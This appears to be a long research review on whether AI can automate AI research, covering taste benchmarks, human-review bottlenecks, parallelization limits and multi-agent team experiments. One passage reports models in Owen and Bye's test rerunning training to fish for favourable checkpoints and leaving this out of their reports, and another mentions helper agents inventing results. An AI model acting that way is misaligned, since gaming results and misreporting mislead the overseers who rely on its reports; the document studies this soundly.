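The results of these tests are compatible, though they might seem to conflict on whether AI can do research as well as an expert. The same models did well on one test and poorly on another. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, scored 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the best human attempts. Fable 5.1 scored about 1.7 on TasteVal but couldn't rebuild a technique it had probably read about. The ranges around both scores are wide, but the contrast between the results is too sharp for differences between models to explain.

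In TasteVal, the model has a specific number to raise, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes. When an experiment lowers the score, the model tries something else. An open-ended project has no score to show an agent that its question has become trivial or that its data can't support the conclusion. To see how much the score helps, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four problems, and Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be chance. The experts had also been able to see the score, so 0.54 may understate the model's efficiency relative to theirs.

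The human standards also differ. TasteVal compared models with experts who had a few hours to read about the field and 40 hours of chip time. The other two tests compared them with finished papers, at least two of which took months. Many experts who did well on TasteVal would probably have had a paper rejected if they had only six days to write it. A model can therefore outperform an expert on a short, well-defined problem and still fall well short of what experts achieve when they choose their own methods over several months.

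The gap remains in more recent models. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and miss the key findings. Epoch analyses AI rather than developing it, so its work is only partly like an AI laboratory's. But the weaknesses closely resemble those Kirgis and colleagues found in older models.

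### Human review as a limit of its own

Even if AI could do every research task, people might still want to check the results. Suppose a task takes a researcher ten hours, and checking an AI's version takes one hour. If every version were good, the researcher could produce at most ten times as much as before. If only one version in four were good, each usable result would take four hours of checking on average, and the researcher could produce at most two and a half times as much. Faster AI would only add to the work waiting to be checked. The maximum would rise only if checking became quicker or more of the AI's versions were good.

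Anthropic has already run into this problem with code, as described earlier, and with ideas. Its staff, working with Claude, now come up with ideas for far more projects and tools than the company can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them.

Unreliable reports make checking slower. In Owen and Bye's test, both models repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. It mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its report. Owen and Bye had to examine each result themselves to find out that the methods didn't work.

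Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents did the opposite and gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against those claims. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. That is encouraging, but a laboratory can't safely skip the checks just because some agents report their failures honestly.

AI can also take over part of the reviewing. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to the code. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that had got past expert engineers and caused earlier failures of claude.ai.

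Judging research is harder than finding bugs. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to get AI reviews of the drafts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that human experts later found, but it listed the fatal ones alongside minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviewer's severity is hard to interpret because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Another reason to doubt AI reviewers is that models in Hong's study sometimes preferred their own work to better work by people.

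Companies can partly choose how long human review limits AI research, because a company can stop checking its models' ideas. It has no such choice about whether the ideas are good. A company that feared losing a race could end human review before its AI reviewers were good enough. Progress might then speed up, or errors might accumulate in the systems that the next generation depended on. OpenAI says it intends its automated researchers to work under human supervision, but that could mean anything from reading every result to looking at an occasional summary.

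### Is research taste a lasting barrier?

People who expect a lasting barrier can point out that taste is hard to teach. A model learns to code partly by running programs and seeing whether they work. But it may take months of expensive experiments to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile, and researchers often disagree even then. Anthropic concedes that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Developing that judgement could require a new kind of AI design, and finding one would itself require taste.

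Models still judge research proposals less well than people do. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research to test whether a model can pick the one experienced researchers prefer. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic estimates that an experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time. But the researchers were judging proposals that nobody had carried out, so a model that disagreed might occasionally have been right. The researchers who set the answers also discussed the proposals first. Before that discussion and a filter for confident judgements, other researchers agreed with them 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

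Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement on real research work. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive turn, showed Claude models only what had happened up to then, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's in 51% of cases for Anthropic's best model in November 2025 and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

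That comparison overstates the models' ability, because Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong. In 127 other cases, where the person's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models with this record could give a stuck researcher a useful second opinion, but if they replaced the researcher, they would often make a good decision worse. Still, the improvement within six months is the best sign that models can learn this kind of judgement.

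Anthropic's more optimistic argument is that taste may be one more skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as it did with explaining jokes and solving riddles. The comparison isn't very strong, because the internet is full of jokes and explanations of them, while researchers seldom publish the directions they abandoned. But laboratories have private records of such decisions and could train models on them. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the leading companies may not yet be training models directly for experimental taste. If so, the gains on TasteVal are a by-product of general improvement, and deliberate training might produce more.

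Better taste makes each experiment more useful, so it could partly compensate for a shortage of chips. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI might automate its own development. This raised the probability that improving taste alone would sustain a runaway acceleration from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste improves as fast in frontier research as on small problems with clear scores, and TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem.

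AI research may not need much taste. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the labs knows how much progress depends on open-ended research, and that the skills they tested might not be essential.

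But major ideas come years apart when people do the work in between. If AI did that work ten times faster, it could take a tenth of the time to use up the improvements that one major idea made possible. Researchers would then need the next major idea much sooner, and a weakness at producing such ideas that hardly mattered at human speed could end the acceleration. Progress could be rapid for some time before this happened, so rapid progress on well-defined problems can't settle whether self-improvement will stall.

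Experts at a workshop described in *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reached no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. The report warned that new data might not resolve the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. People who think most progress comes from steady tuning can take the TasteVal results as evidence that the last important bottleneck is easing, while those who think it depends on rare new ideas will put more weight on the 540 submissions without one.

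## Could many near-identical AI engineers speed up research?

Once an AI model can do a research job, its developer can run as many copies of it as the available chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that this could make the research workforce about a thousand times larger than today's. But research wouldn't become a thousand times faster, even with enough chips for everyone's experiments.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) compares research with manufacturing. A manufacturer that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same things twice. But doubling the number of researchers doesn't guarantee twice as much progress. If a second team designs the same algorithm as the first, the company gains almost nothing, because everyone could already use the first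 team's algorithm.

### Where the extra effort goes

Some of the extra effort is duplicated, since ten researchers who want to make a training program faster may all start with the same obvious change. Researchers also lose time waiting, because they often can't choose the second experiment before seeing the result of the first. Larger teams spend more time learning what everyone else has found and combining their work. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three AI laboratories working in parallel reached milestones sooner than one working alone, but they cost about three times as much and did some redundant work.

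The duplication penalty, λ, combines these losses in one number. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and if it is 0.3, only about four times as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a milder value of 0.75 for technology across the whole economy, which would speed up progress by a factor of 32.

Even at 0.3, the lowest of these values, a workforce a thousand times larger would do research about eight times as fast. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it "a strong assumption" that hundreds of thousands or millions of AI researchers would make a negligible difference, and an eightfold speedup supports that view. But an explosion needs more than one large jump in speed. At 0.3, each further doubling of the workforce would speed up research by only 23%, and that gain has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

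Historical estimates of r, the returns to research, already include any losses of this kind that human teams suffered at the time. If AI copies lose about as much as people did, these losses are no extra reason to expect a stall, although larger losses with the same r do make any acceleration more gradual. The estimates are too high for AI copies only if the losses get worse when the workforce is enormous or when all its members are alike. They could be too low if copies work together better than people do.

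A simple mathematical model of a research community gives some idea of how much communication matters. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who each act once per unit of time on average, either adding one step to their own knowledge or copying a colleague's. In the best-informed version, everyone knows who is ahead, those at the front make discoveries, and everyone else catches up.

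With N researchers, the front advances by about √(2N/π) steps per unit of time. That is about 8 steps for a hundred researchers and 80 for ten thousand, so a hundred times as many researchers advance it only ten times as fast, and λ is 0.5. Discoveries make up only 8% of actions in the smaller community and 0.8% in the larger one, and the rest are spent catching up.

In the version where researchers have the least information, they don't know how much anyone knows, including themselves, so they choose at random between trying to discover something and copying a random colleague. By Nunn and colleagues' formula, a community of any size then progresses at most about 1.44 times as fast as one researcher who works alone and spends no time learning from others.

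The model is very simplified. It assumes that all researchers climb the same ladder of knowledge, so they can't divide a problem into parts, and that catching up takes as long as making a discovery. The second assumption is a poor fit for AI systems that can load one another's notes. If catching up took no time, all N researchers would always be at the frontier, and research speed would rise in proportion to their number. Nunn and colleagues also suggest that catching up may explain part of the long decline in output per researcher, which economists usually take as a sign that ideas are getting harder to find. To the extent that it does, past data would overstate how quickly research would get harder for AI researchers.

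### A limit on how many researchers a laboratory can use

In the standard growth equation, adding researchers always speeds up research. At λ = 0.5, a company could make research go a hundred times faster by using ten thousand times as many researchers. Trammell finds this implausible and develops an alternative in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

His example is a factory where robots make robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in the next ten minutes. They would have to identify improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, and better robots might let them rebuild the factory much faster. Until they had such tools, extra engineers beyond some number would be useless. The example convincingly shows that a limit exists,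 but ten minutes is an extreme case, and it doesn't show how many AI researchers a laboratory could use over a month.

Trammell therefore adds a separate input, "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Systems that coordinate teams of AI agents are one example. Useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can absorb. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. Automation could reverse this, because the number of automated researchers might grow much faster than the ability to organise them.

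The outcome depends on how quickly the tools improve. In the earlier example, each doubling of software efficiency needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the first takes two months, and the explosion comes within eight months. That result assumes that the laboratory can use all its AI researchers each time their number doubles. This is Trammell's first case, in which the tools keep up with the workforce and the conventional prediction holds.

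In his second case, the tools improve more slowly than the workforce grows, but still fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of research. If the number of researchers the laboratory can use rises by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2 with each doubling, each doubling takes 88% as long as the last. The explosion still happens, but it takes 17 months.

In the third case, the tools improve only fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. The usable workforce grows by a factor of 1.5 with each doubling of software efficiency, and every doubling takes two months. Efficiency would still improve 64-fold a year, far faster than in the past, but the feedback would no longer accelerate it, so recursive self-improvement would have stalled. If the tools improved even more slowly, each doubling would take longer than the last.

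A high estimate of r therefore isn't enough to show that an explosion will happen. If software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, Trammell's model predicts no explosion with fixed inputs, just as the standard model does. If software has improved faster, the outcome also depends on how quickly people or AI systems can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied this. He still thinks automating research will probably cause a technological explosion, and he doesn't claim that the limit on useful researchers will necessarily delay one.

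### Why a laboratory can't try everything at once

A company could not avoid the problem by running every possible experiment and keeping the best result, however many chips it had. Trammell shows this with a model that has ten trillion adjustable numbers, each of which can take only two values. Such a model has 2 to the power of ten trillion possible versions. Just storing them with today's technology would take a structure so big that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

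Real laboratories can run only a small number of experiments, and they use the results of earlier ones to choose the next. Each experiment also contains calculations that depend on earlier calculations. More chips let laboratories run more experiments at once, but they can't shorten a chain of steps that must happen in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues) argues that AI models face the same limit on some problems. One of its examples is difficult mathematics, where language models stopped improving until developers had them work through intermediate steps.

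AI researchers could do their own part of the work faster than people because they can think faster as well as being more numerous. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines a laboratory with the same total computing power as a real one but fewer researchers and much less time. It argues that anyone who expects this laboratory to make far less progress should also expect a large, fast AI workforce to make far more. Speed also avoids much of the duplication penalty. At λ = 0.5, ten times as many researchers work only about three times as fast, whereas the same researchers thinking ten times as fast would finish their thinking in a tenth of the time, though they would still have to wait for experiments to run.

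Dividing the work among many agents is also hard. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, which forecasts steady progress rather than runaway acceleration, describes a researcher who gains a lot from three or four agents working on separate tasks. Some people can make good use of thirty or forty, but few could think of three or four hundred tasks a day. The essay predicts that AI managers will have the same problem.

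That prediction seems less certain. Anthropic's staff and Claude already suggest more projects than the company can pursue. A laboratory is therefore unlikely to run out of tasks, though it could easily run out of distinct tasks that are worth the computing power.

Trammell proposes measuring the limit directly. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and see how much progress each group made in a fixed time. This would show when additional agents started to repeat work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far that point could move. Every group would start from the same software, so researchers could separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the rising difficulty of research, which historical data mix together.

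His paper also suggests looking back at past improvements to NanoGPT. If each one works independently, people could have discovered them all at once, but if they work only in combination, people probably had to find them in order. Because NanoGPT has a clear score and runs quickly, either study could make AI research look easier to divide than it is. Open-ended projects, where researchers first have to decide what counts as success, may have a much lower limit.

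### What copies can do that human teams can't

A new employee may need months to learn a company's code and years to become an expert. A new copy of an AI model starts with everything the model knows, and can start with the full context of another copy's project. Copies can share code, experiment records and results in forms that other machines can read immediately. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to cause a large, one-time increase in how many can work together. He doesn't expect it to remove the limit on that number, so a workforce that kept growing could reach the limit later.

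AI researchers also presumably won't leave to found or join competitors. Trammell notes that some economic models predict faster technological progress as a result. But rival companies can still duplicate each other's work, because they keep many of their results secret. A million copies at one company can't learn from failed experiments that another never publishes.

A laboratory that keeps hiring engineers from a limited pool of talent will eventually have to accept weaker ones. Copying also avoids this problem. In a discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post about a paper that Tom Davidson co-wrote, his co-author imagines a machine that can duplicate Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. Every copy would be as good as the original. The copies would all start with the same ideas and training, but they could retrain and develop new ideas, as people can. Davidson's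 co-author therefore expects the amount of research labour to grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

If falling standards caused part of the duplication penalty in the past, that part would not apply to AI. But a critic in the same discussion accepts the argument only for the first few copies. The critic says a large company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory", with her blind spots built into every decision, whereas science has usually advanced through collaboration and fierce disagreement between different people.

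### How much is a thousandth opinion worth?

Copies of one model share its knowledge, its habits and its mistakes. The cost of this depends on what they are doing. Imagine that a laboratory asks n copies to estimate how much a proposed change will improve its next model, and then averages their answers. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, the average is only as accurate as an average of this many independent estimates:

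n / (1 + 0.2(n − 1))

If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.2, averaging estimates from ten copies is as accurate as averaging about 3.6 independent estimates. A hundred copies are equivalent to 4.8 independent estimates, and a thousand to just under five. No number of copies can be equivalent to more than five, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ from one copy to the next. The value of 0.2 is an illustration, and copies of one model could well be more alike. At a correlation of 0.5, the maximum would be two.

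The formula applies to averaging opinions, not to work that copies can divide. If a thousand copies each fix a different bug or test a different setting, they do a thousand pieces of work, even if they all think exactly alike. The loss from thinking alike matters most for judgements that affect the whole laboratory, such as which research direction should get most of its chips.

Searching for ideas falls somewhere in between. If ten researchers each have an independent 10% chance of thinking of a useful approach, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. If ten copies are so alike that either all think of it or none does, the chance is still 10%. Trammell regards the similarity of today's models as a severe limitation. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

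### Does variety improve results?

The best evidence comes from Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*. They studied 11,000 attempts by AI agents at 75 machine-learning competitions that people had previously entered. They measured variety by recording which types of model each agent planned to train in its first ideas, up to five per attempt. Agents with more varied plans won medals more often, with a correlation of 0.57.

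That correlation could arise because better AI models are both more skilled and more varied. The results form two clusters, one of stronger models and one of weaker models. Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test on 22 of the competitions. All the agents used the same AI model, DeepSeek R1, but some received instructions meant to make them propose similar ideas. With less variety, the share of attempts that won a medal fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one search method and from 47.0% to 38.6% with the other.

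Variety did help, but about half of the drop seems to come from just two competitions, both about converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and failing to get it working in the time allowed. The more varied agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other plans to fall back on. Variety helped partly by making up for bad engineering, and agents have become much better engineers since then. Audran-Reiss and colleagues suspect that as coding improves, variety will matter more for exploring different ideas, but their experiment couldn't test this. The new instructions may also have affected the agents in ways other than making their ideas more similar.

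*FML-bench* (2025), a set of machine-learning research tasks, gives a similar but more qualified result. Among agent systems that used the same underlying model, those that explored more varied approaches tended to do better. When the agent system stayed the same and the model changed, variety alone did not determine performance, because the models also differed in reasoning and coding ability. A laboratory would therefore be unwise to replace its best model with a weaker one just to add variety.

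AI systems also seem to produce less variety than their numbers would suggest. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang generated 37,802 research ideas with six language models and four agent systems, and concluded that AI concentrates the search for ideas around existing work instead of broadening it. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found that stronger models with more training in giving the answers people want had better individual ideas, but that each extra idea added less and less variety. Giving some agents authority over others reduced variety further, which is a problem for a laboratory that plans to put one AI manager in charge of many AI workers.

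Using models from several companies may not be enough to fix this. Kirgis and colleagues repeated only one project with an OpenAI model, but the result suggests that models from different developers can share weaknesses in how they do research.

### Can developers make the copies differ?

Developers have some control over variety even without changing the model. In the study by Audran-Reiss and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model ran inside two different agent systems. Two types of machine-learning model made up 70% of the first ideas in one system, while four types made up about the same share in the other. *IDEAgent* (2026) uses a group of agents to search deliberately for ideas that are both good and different from one another. Its developers argue that earlier systems pursued only one of those aims, and often produced either near-duplicates or large numbers of trivial and unsound ideas.

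Instructions can help a model use more of what it knows, but to add knowledge it lacks, developers could train copies on different material or let them learn from different projects. Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human teams, because artificial neural networks are far easier to reshape than brains. But copies are easy to coordinate partly because they share the same background, so the more their training differed, the more they would have to explain to one another.

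A more varied workforce also leaves the laboratory with more ideas to judge. Two researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought that AI would produce many ideas fairly easily, and that telling the good from the bad would be harder. Another said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few have a very large impact. The laboratory could test many of the ideas that were cheap to test, giving each copy a different one. For ideas that were too expensive to test, it would have to rely on its models' judgement, and a thousand copies with the same blind spot could all reject the same good idea.

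## What happens when large teams of AI agents work on one problem?

In 2026, researchers gave the same problem to different-sized teams of AI agents, the largest with 1,024 members. Some teams kept improving as they grew, some gained nothing from extra agents, and a few got worse. These results seem to conflict partly because some experimenters gave every team the same amount of time, while others gave every team the same budget.

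Suppose the duplication penalty λ is 0.5, so that four agents work twice as fast as one. In a day, the team gets twice as far as a single agent but costs four times as much. On a single agent's budget for the day, the team can run for only six hours and gets half as far. With no duplication penalty (λ = 1), the team would get four times as far in a day and would tie with the single agent on equal budgets. So a team that ties with a single agent on the same budget may have done very well, because it needed only a quarter of the time.

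### Bigger teams with the same deadline

The largest of these experiments comes from Microsoft. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) asked teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch, without internet access, and scored each team by the share of tests its program passed. Every team had six hours, but inference compute could grow with team size, so the largest team could use roughly a thousand times as much as a single agent.

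In tests by Zhan and colleagues on five very hard tasks, the average pass rate was 19.3% with one agent, 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. They tried 1,024 agents on only one task, rebuilding pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. On that task, one agent passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents passed 50.9%, and 1,024 passed 55.1%. Each doubling of the team there added about 2.4 percentage points on average up to 128 agents, and about 1.4 beyond that.

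The tests that remained were probably harder to pass, so the smaller gains don't necessarily mean that the extra agents wasted more effort. The time each team took to reach the same score is a more informative measure. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, 32 agents by the one-hour check, and eight agents by the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents therefore reached 30% about three times as fast, though this figure is rough because the checks were half an hour apart.

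These teams had no manager. All the agents had the same instructions, and each one claimed a piece of work, did it, tested it and merged it into the shared code. The bigger teams still developed specialised roles. With 128 agents, some chose reviewers who had worked on similar code before. With 1,024, several agents specialised in merging, and an agent with finished code contacted a few of them and used whichever replied first. *Lossy self-improvement* predicted that managing hundreds of agents would be a bottleneck, and these teams are some evidence against that because nobody had to assign the work. But rebuilding a program is unusually easy to divide up, because the original program defines what each part should do.

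A test at NTT Research, a company laboratory, had a very different result. According to Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, each agent saw a small part of a hidden flag, and the group had to work out which country it belonged to. Among groups of 4 to 128 agents, accuracy peaked at 16 and then declined, even though larger groups used more tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. In one example, 16 agents agreed on the right country, while 64 split between two. The extra agents brought more evidence for the right answer but also more support for a wrong one.

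The flag test is about reaching agreement, so it is weak evidence about work that agents can divide up and check. It is more like choosing a laboratory's research direction than fixing a thousand bugs. The way the group made its decision also mattered. In a separate comparison, results improved a lot when a stronger model read all the reports and decided. There is therefore no reason to treat 16 agents as a general limit. The same is true of eight, which *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) found to be the most efficient team size for building web applications. The paper's scaling test measured tokens used per agent, not how good the applications were.

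### Bigger teams with the same budget

Earlier experiments suggested that large teams were a poor use of money. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 tests from 2025 in which Kim and colleagues kept the token budget constant. Teams did up to 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which splits into independent parts. They did 39% to 70% worse at planning in the video game Minecraft, where each step changes the materials available for the next. Kim and colleagues recommended using at most three or four agents on a limited budget.

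More recent tests run for much longer, and this can change the result. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave teams of 1, 3, 7 and 15 agents a billion tokens per team to make a small program run faster on a simulated chip. After a quarter of the budget, the single agent was about level with the team of three and well ahead of the two larger teams. Its program took 1,151 steps, and the 15-agent team's took 1,325. By the end, the single agent's program took 1,109 steps and the 15-agent team's took 1,107. The team finished in just under 15 hours, 6.6 times as fast as the single agent, which took 98 hours.

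The team got the same result from the same number of tokens, so it doesn't seem to have wasted much work. It was less than 15 times as fast because each agent used tokens less than half as quickly as the agent working alone. The agents may have spent more of their time waiting for test results or new assignments.

Zhang and colleagues also tested different team sizes on four large software projects. The best team size was one agent for one project, three for another and seven for the remaining two. Teams of 15 were never the best, although they finished about seven times as fast as single agents. The researchers ran most team sizes only once per project because a long run can cost thousands of dollars, so some of these differences may be due to luck.

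Long runs can also make agents less productive. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four independent agents that together had the same budget, running each of four tasks three times. On three of the tasks, the four agents did 10% to 21% better on average. They gained nothing on the remaining task, improving the training of a small language model, which was the closest to real AI research.

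A tie on equal budgets could mean that the four agents worked almost four times as fast, or that all the agents got stuck at about the same level. The second explanation is possible because Tan and colleagues found that agents often stop making progress well before their money runs out.

The agents got stuck partly because they kept a growing record of their own attempts, which made them cautious. In one task, the typical change shrank from about 150 lines of code to 30. To fix this, Tan and colleagues deleted everything except the best solution so far and started again with fresh agents. They tested this on a team of four that had stopped improving on a programming contest problem. Starting again improved the score by 9.2%, compared with 1.4% for letting the team continue, and cost less than two-thirds as much. A team that started again three times, and whose members could see one another's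 solutions, reduced the small language model's prediction error by about 2%.

A plateau at four agents can therefore come from how engineers set up the team, and they may be able to fix it with fresh starts. But each fresh start helped less than the one before on the contest problem, with the first improving the average score by 11%, the second by 5% and the third by 2%.

Some teams even beat a single agent given the same total chip time. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta (2026) entered teams of up to eight agents in 30 machine-learning competitions, with one chip per agent. Eight agents working for 3 hours did slightly better than one agent working for 24, though the gap was within the margin of error. The team's lead grew from about 3 percentile points to 7.5 as both used more chip time. This comparison doesn't count the cost of running the underlying model.

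The team could keep several promising solutions going at once, which made it less likely to get stuck on a mediocre one. This worked only when the agents built on one another's work. Eight agents that shared nothing levelled off at about the same place as one. Going from four agents to eight also added little. After 24 hours, one agent had reached the 57th percentile of human competitors, four had reached the 71st, and eight had reached the 72nd.

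Developers can also train a model for teamwork. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained one to act as both a manager and up to eight specialists, and rewarded every member for the team's result. Across 12 benchmarks, the full team scored about as well as a single agent that used the same number of tokens, in about a third of the time. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from logs to remove delays caused by busy servers.

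The largest team was often not the best. On difficult mathematical proofs, a model trained to work in teams scored 24% alone, 45% with four specialists and 39% with eight. On hard software repairs, it scored 27% alone, 35% with two specialists and 24% with eight. Two other models without this training did worse in teams of eight specialists than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Teamwork may be a skill that models can learn, although the training may partly have taught the model to use the particular software involved.

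### What makes a team work

Agents that can do a job alone may still be bad at helping one another. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a simple game where each needed information that the others held. Sharing it carried no penalty, and the researchers told every agent to maximise the group's total earnings. Teams of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as perfect players would have, while teams of the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 79%.

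When software answered all requests automatically, the o3 teams' performance rose to 95%. The agents had understood the tasks but often failed to pass on what their teammates needed. A small reward for sharing helped models that had this problem, and more explicit instructions helped models that struggled with the tasks themselves. The study is weak evidence for a lasting limit because these remedies are simple and all eight models date from 2025. But it shows that a more capable model doesn't necessarily cooperate better.

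Communication overhead in large teams is smaller than one might expect. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded the messages and shared files in 1,902 runs of small programming tasks, with teams of up to 16 agents, and measured spending instead of holding it fixed. At first, the number of messages grew almost with the square of the team size, because every agent introduced itself to every other agent. But these introductions happened mostly at the start of each run, and agents in the largest teams began messaging everyone at once.

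On a task that needed a lot of discussion, eight-agent teams produced about 42% less text when they wrote things down in shared files. The same practice added overhead on a task where the agents already relied on files. When eight agents shared a specification that had only four parts, the four with nothing to contribute sent 62% of the messages.

More discussion didn't always solve the problem. One task was a calculation with eight steps, each assigned to a different agent. The agents had to decide whether to round the result after every step or only at the end. They discussed this in all ten runs but never agreed, and they failed the task every time. The decision concerned how their steps fit together, so no agent was responsible for making it.

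Destefanis and Aste found that telling one agent it was the coordinator made no reliable difference. Zhang and colleagues had much better results with an agent they called the Advisor, which could assign work. When they removed that power, progress over the next 100 million tokens fell by 10% to 84%, depending on the task and the stage of the run. The Advisor accounted for only 1.2% to 2.3% of the cost of running the models.

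The coordinator in the first study had a title but few duties, whereas the other coordinator, the Advisor, received a summary of everyone's results and gave each agent a specific experiment. Without those assignments, several agents would build the same feature. Coordination took more effort in the teams that Zarov and colleagues trained, rising from 12% of working time with one specialist to 30% with eight, though that share still grew more slowly than the team did.

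Sharing results can also do harm. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents speed up programs that run on AI chips. In some teams the agents worked independently, in others they shared what they learned, and in others they also had distinct research roles. Each agent had an hour, but Zhou and colleagues didn't check whether sharing and roles used more computing power overall.

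Sharing alone improved the result in five of seven comparisons. In the other two, the final programs were 13% and 31% slower than those of independent agents. Teams with both sharing and roles produced the fastest program in all seven, 2% to 28% faster than the independent agents' programs. There were no repeated runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern fits the concern that near-identical agents will all follow the same idea. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues let agents read everyone else's full history, the agents finished with a program about 20% slower than when each saw only its own assignment and results.

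The agents seem to need one another's best solutions but not the full history of how each was found. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to run very large teams, since a good solution is much shorter than its history.

### Why mathematics may be easier to divide

The biggest team so far worked on a mathematical problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down after a finite time. This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that the company also released a version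 of the proof that a computer can check.

This shows that a company can get an extraordinary result by using ten thousand agents on one problem, but not how much the last nine thousand contributed. OpenAI used an internal model that it described as much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and a hundred copies of that model might also have succeeded, only later. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI also said it had started after hearing a rumour, and later believed that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had a solution too. Knowing that a problem is probably solvable makes it much easier to justify spending millions on it.

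*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes an Anthropic project in which dozens of agents, working under one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the agents' task was to translate it, and everything it relies on, into a language in which a computer can check every step. The project is therefore good evidence that agents can divide up an enormous job whose outline is known, but weaker evidence that they can make discoveries.

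Mathematics makes this possible partly because a long proof consists of many smaller statements, called lemmas. Once someone has stated a lemma precisely, an agent can prove it without knowing what the others are doing, and another agent can use it even before anyone has proved it. The proof checker rejects parts that don't fit together, so a disagreement like the one about rounding can't go unnoticed.

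Failed attempts also do little harm. If a thousand agents try to prove the same lemma and one succeeds, the checker can identify the correct proof with very little computation. People don't have to read the failed attempts, or even most of the correct proof, but they do have to check that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should, because the checker can't detect when a correct proof answers the wrong question. Human review is a much smaller obstacle here than in AI research, which it could severely limit.

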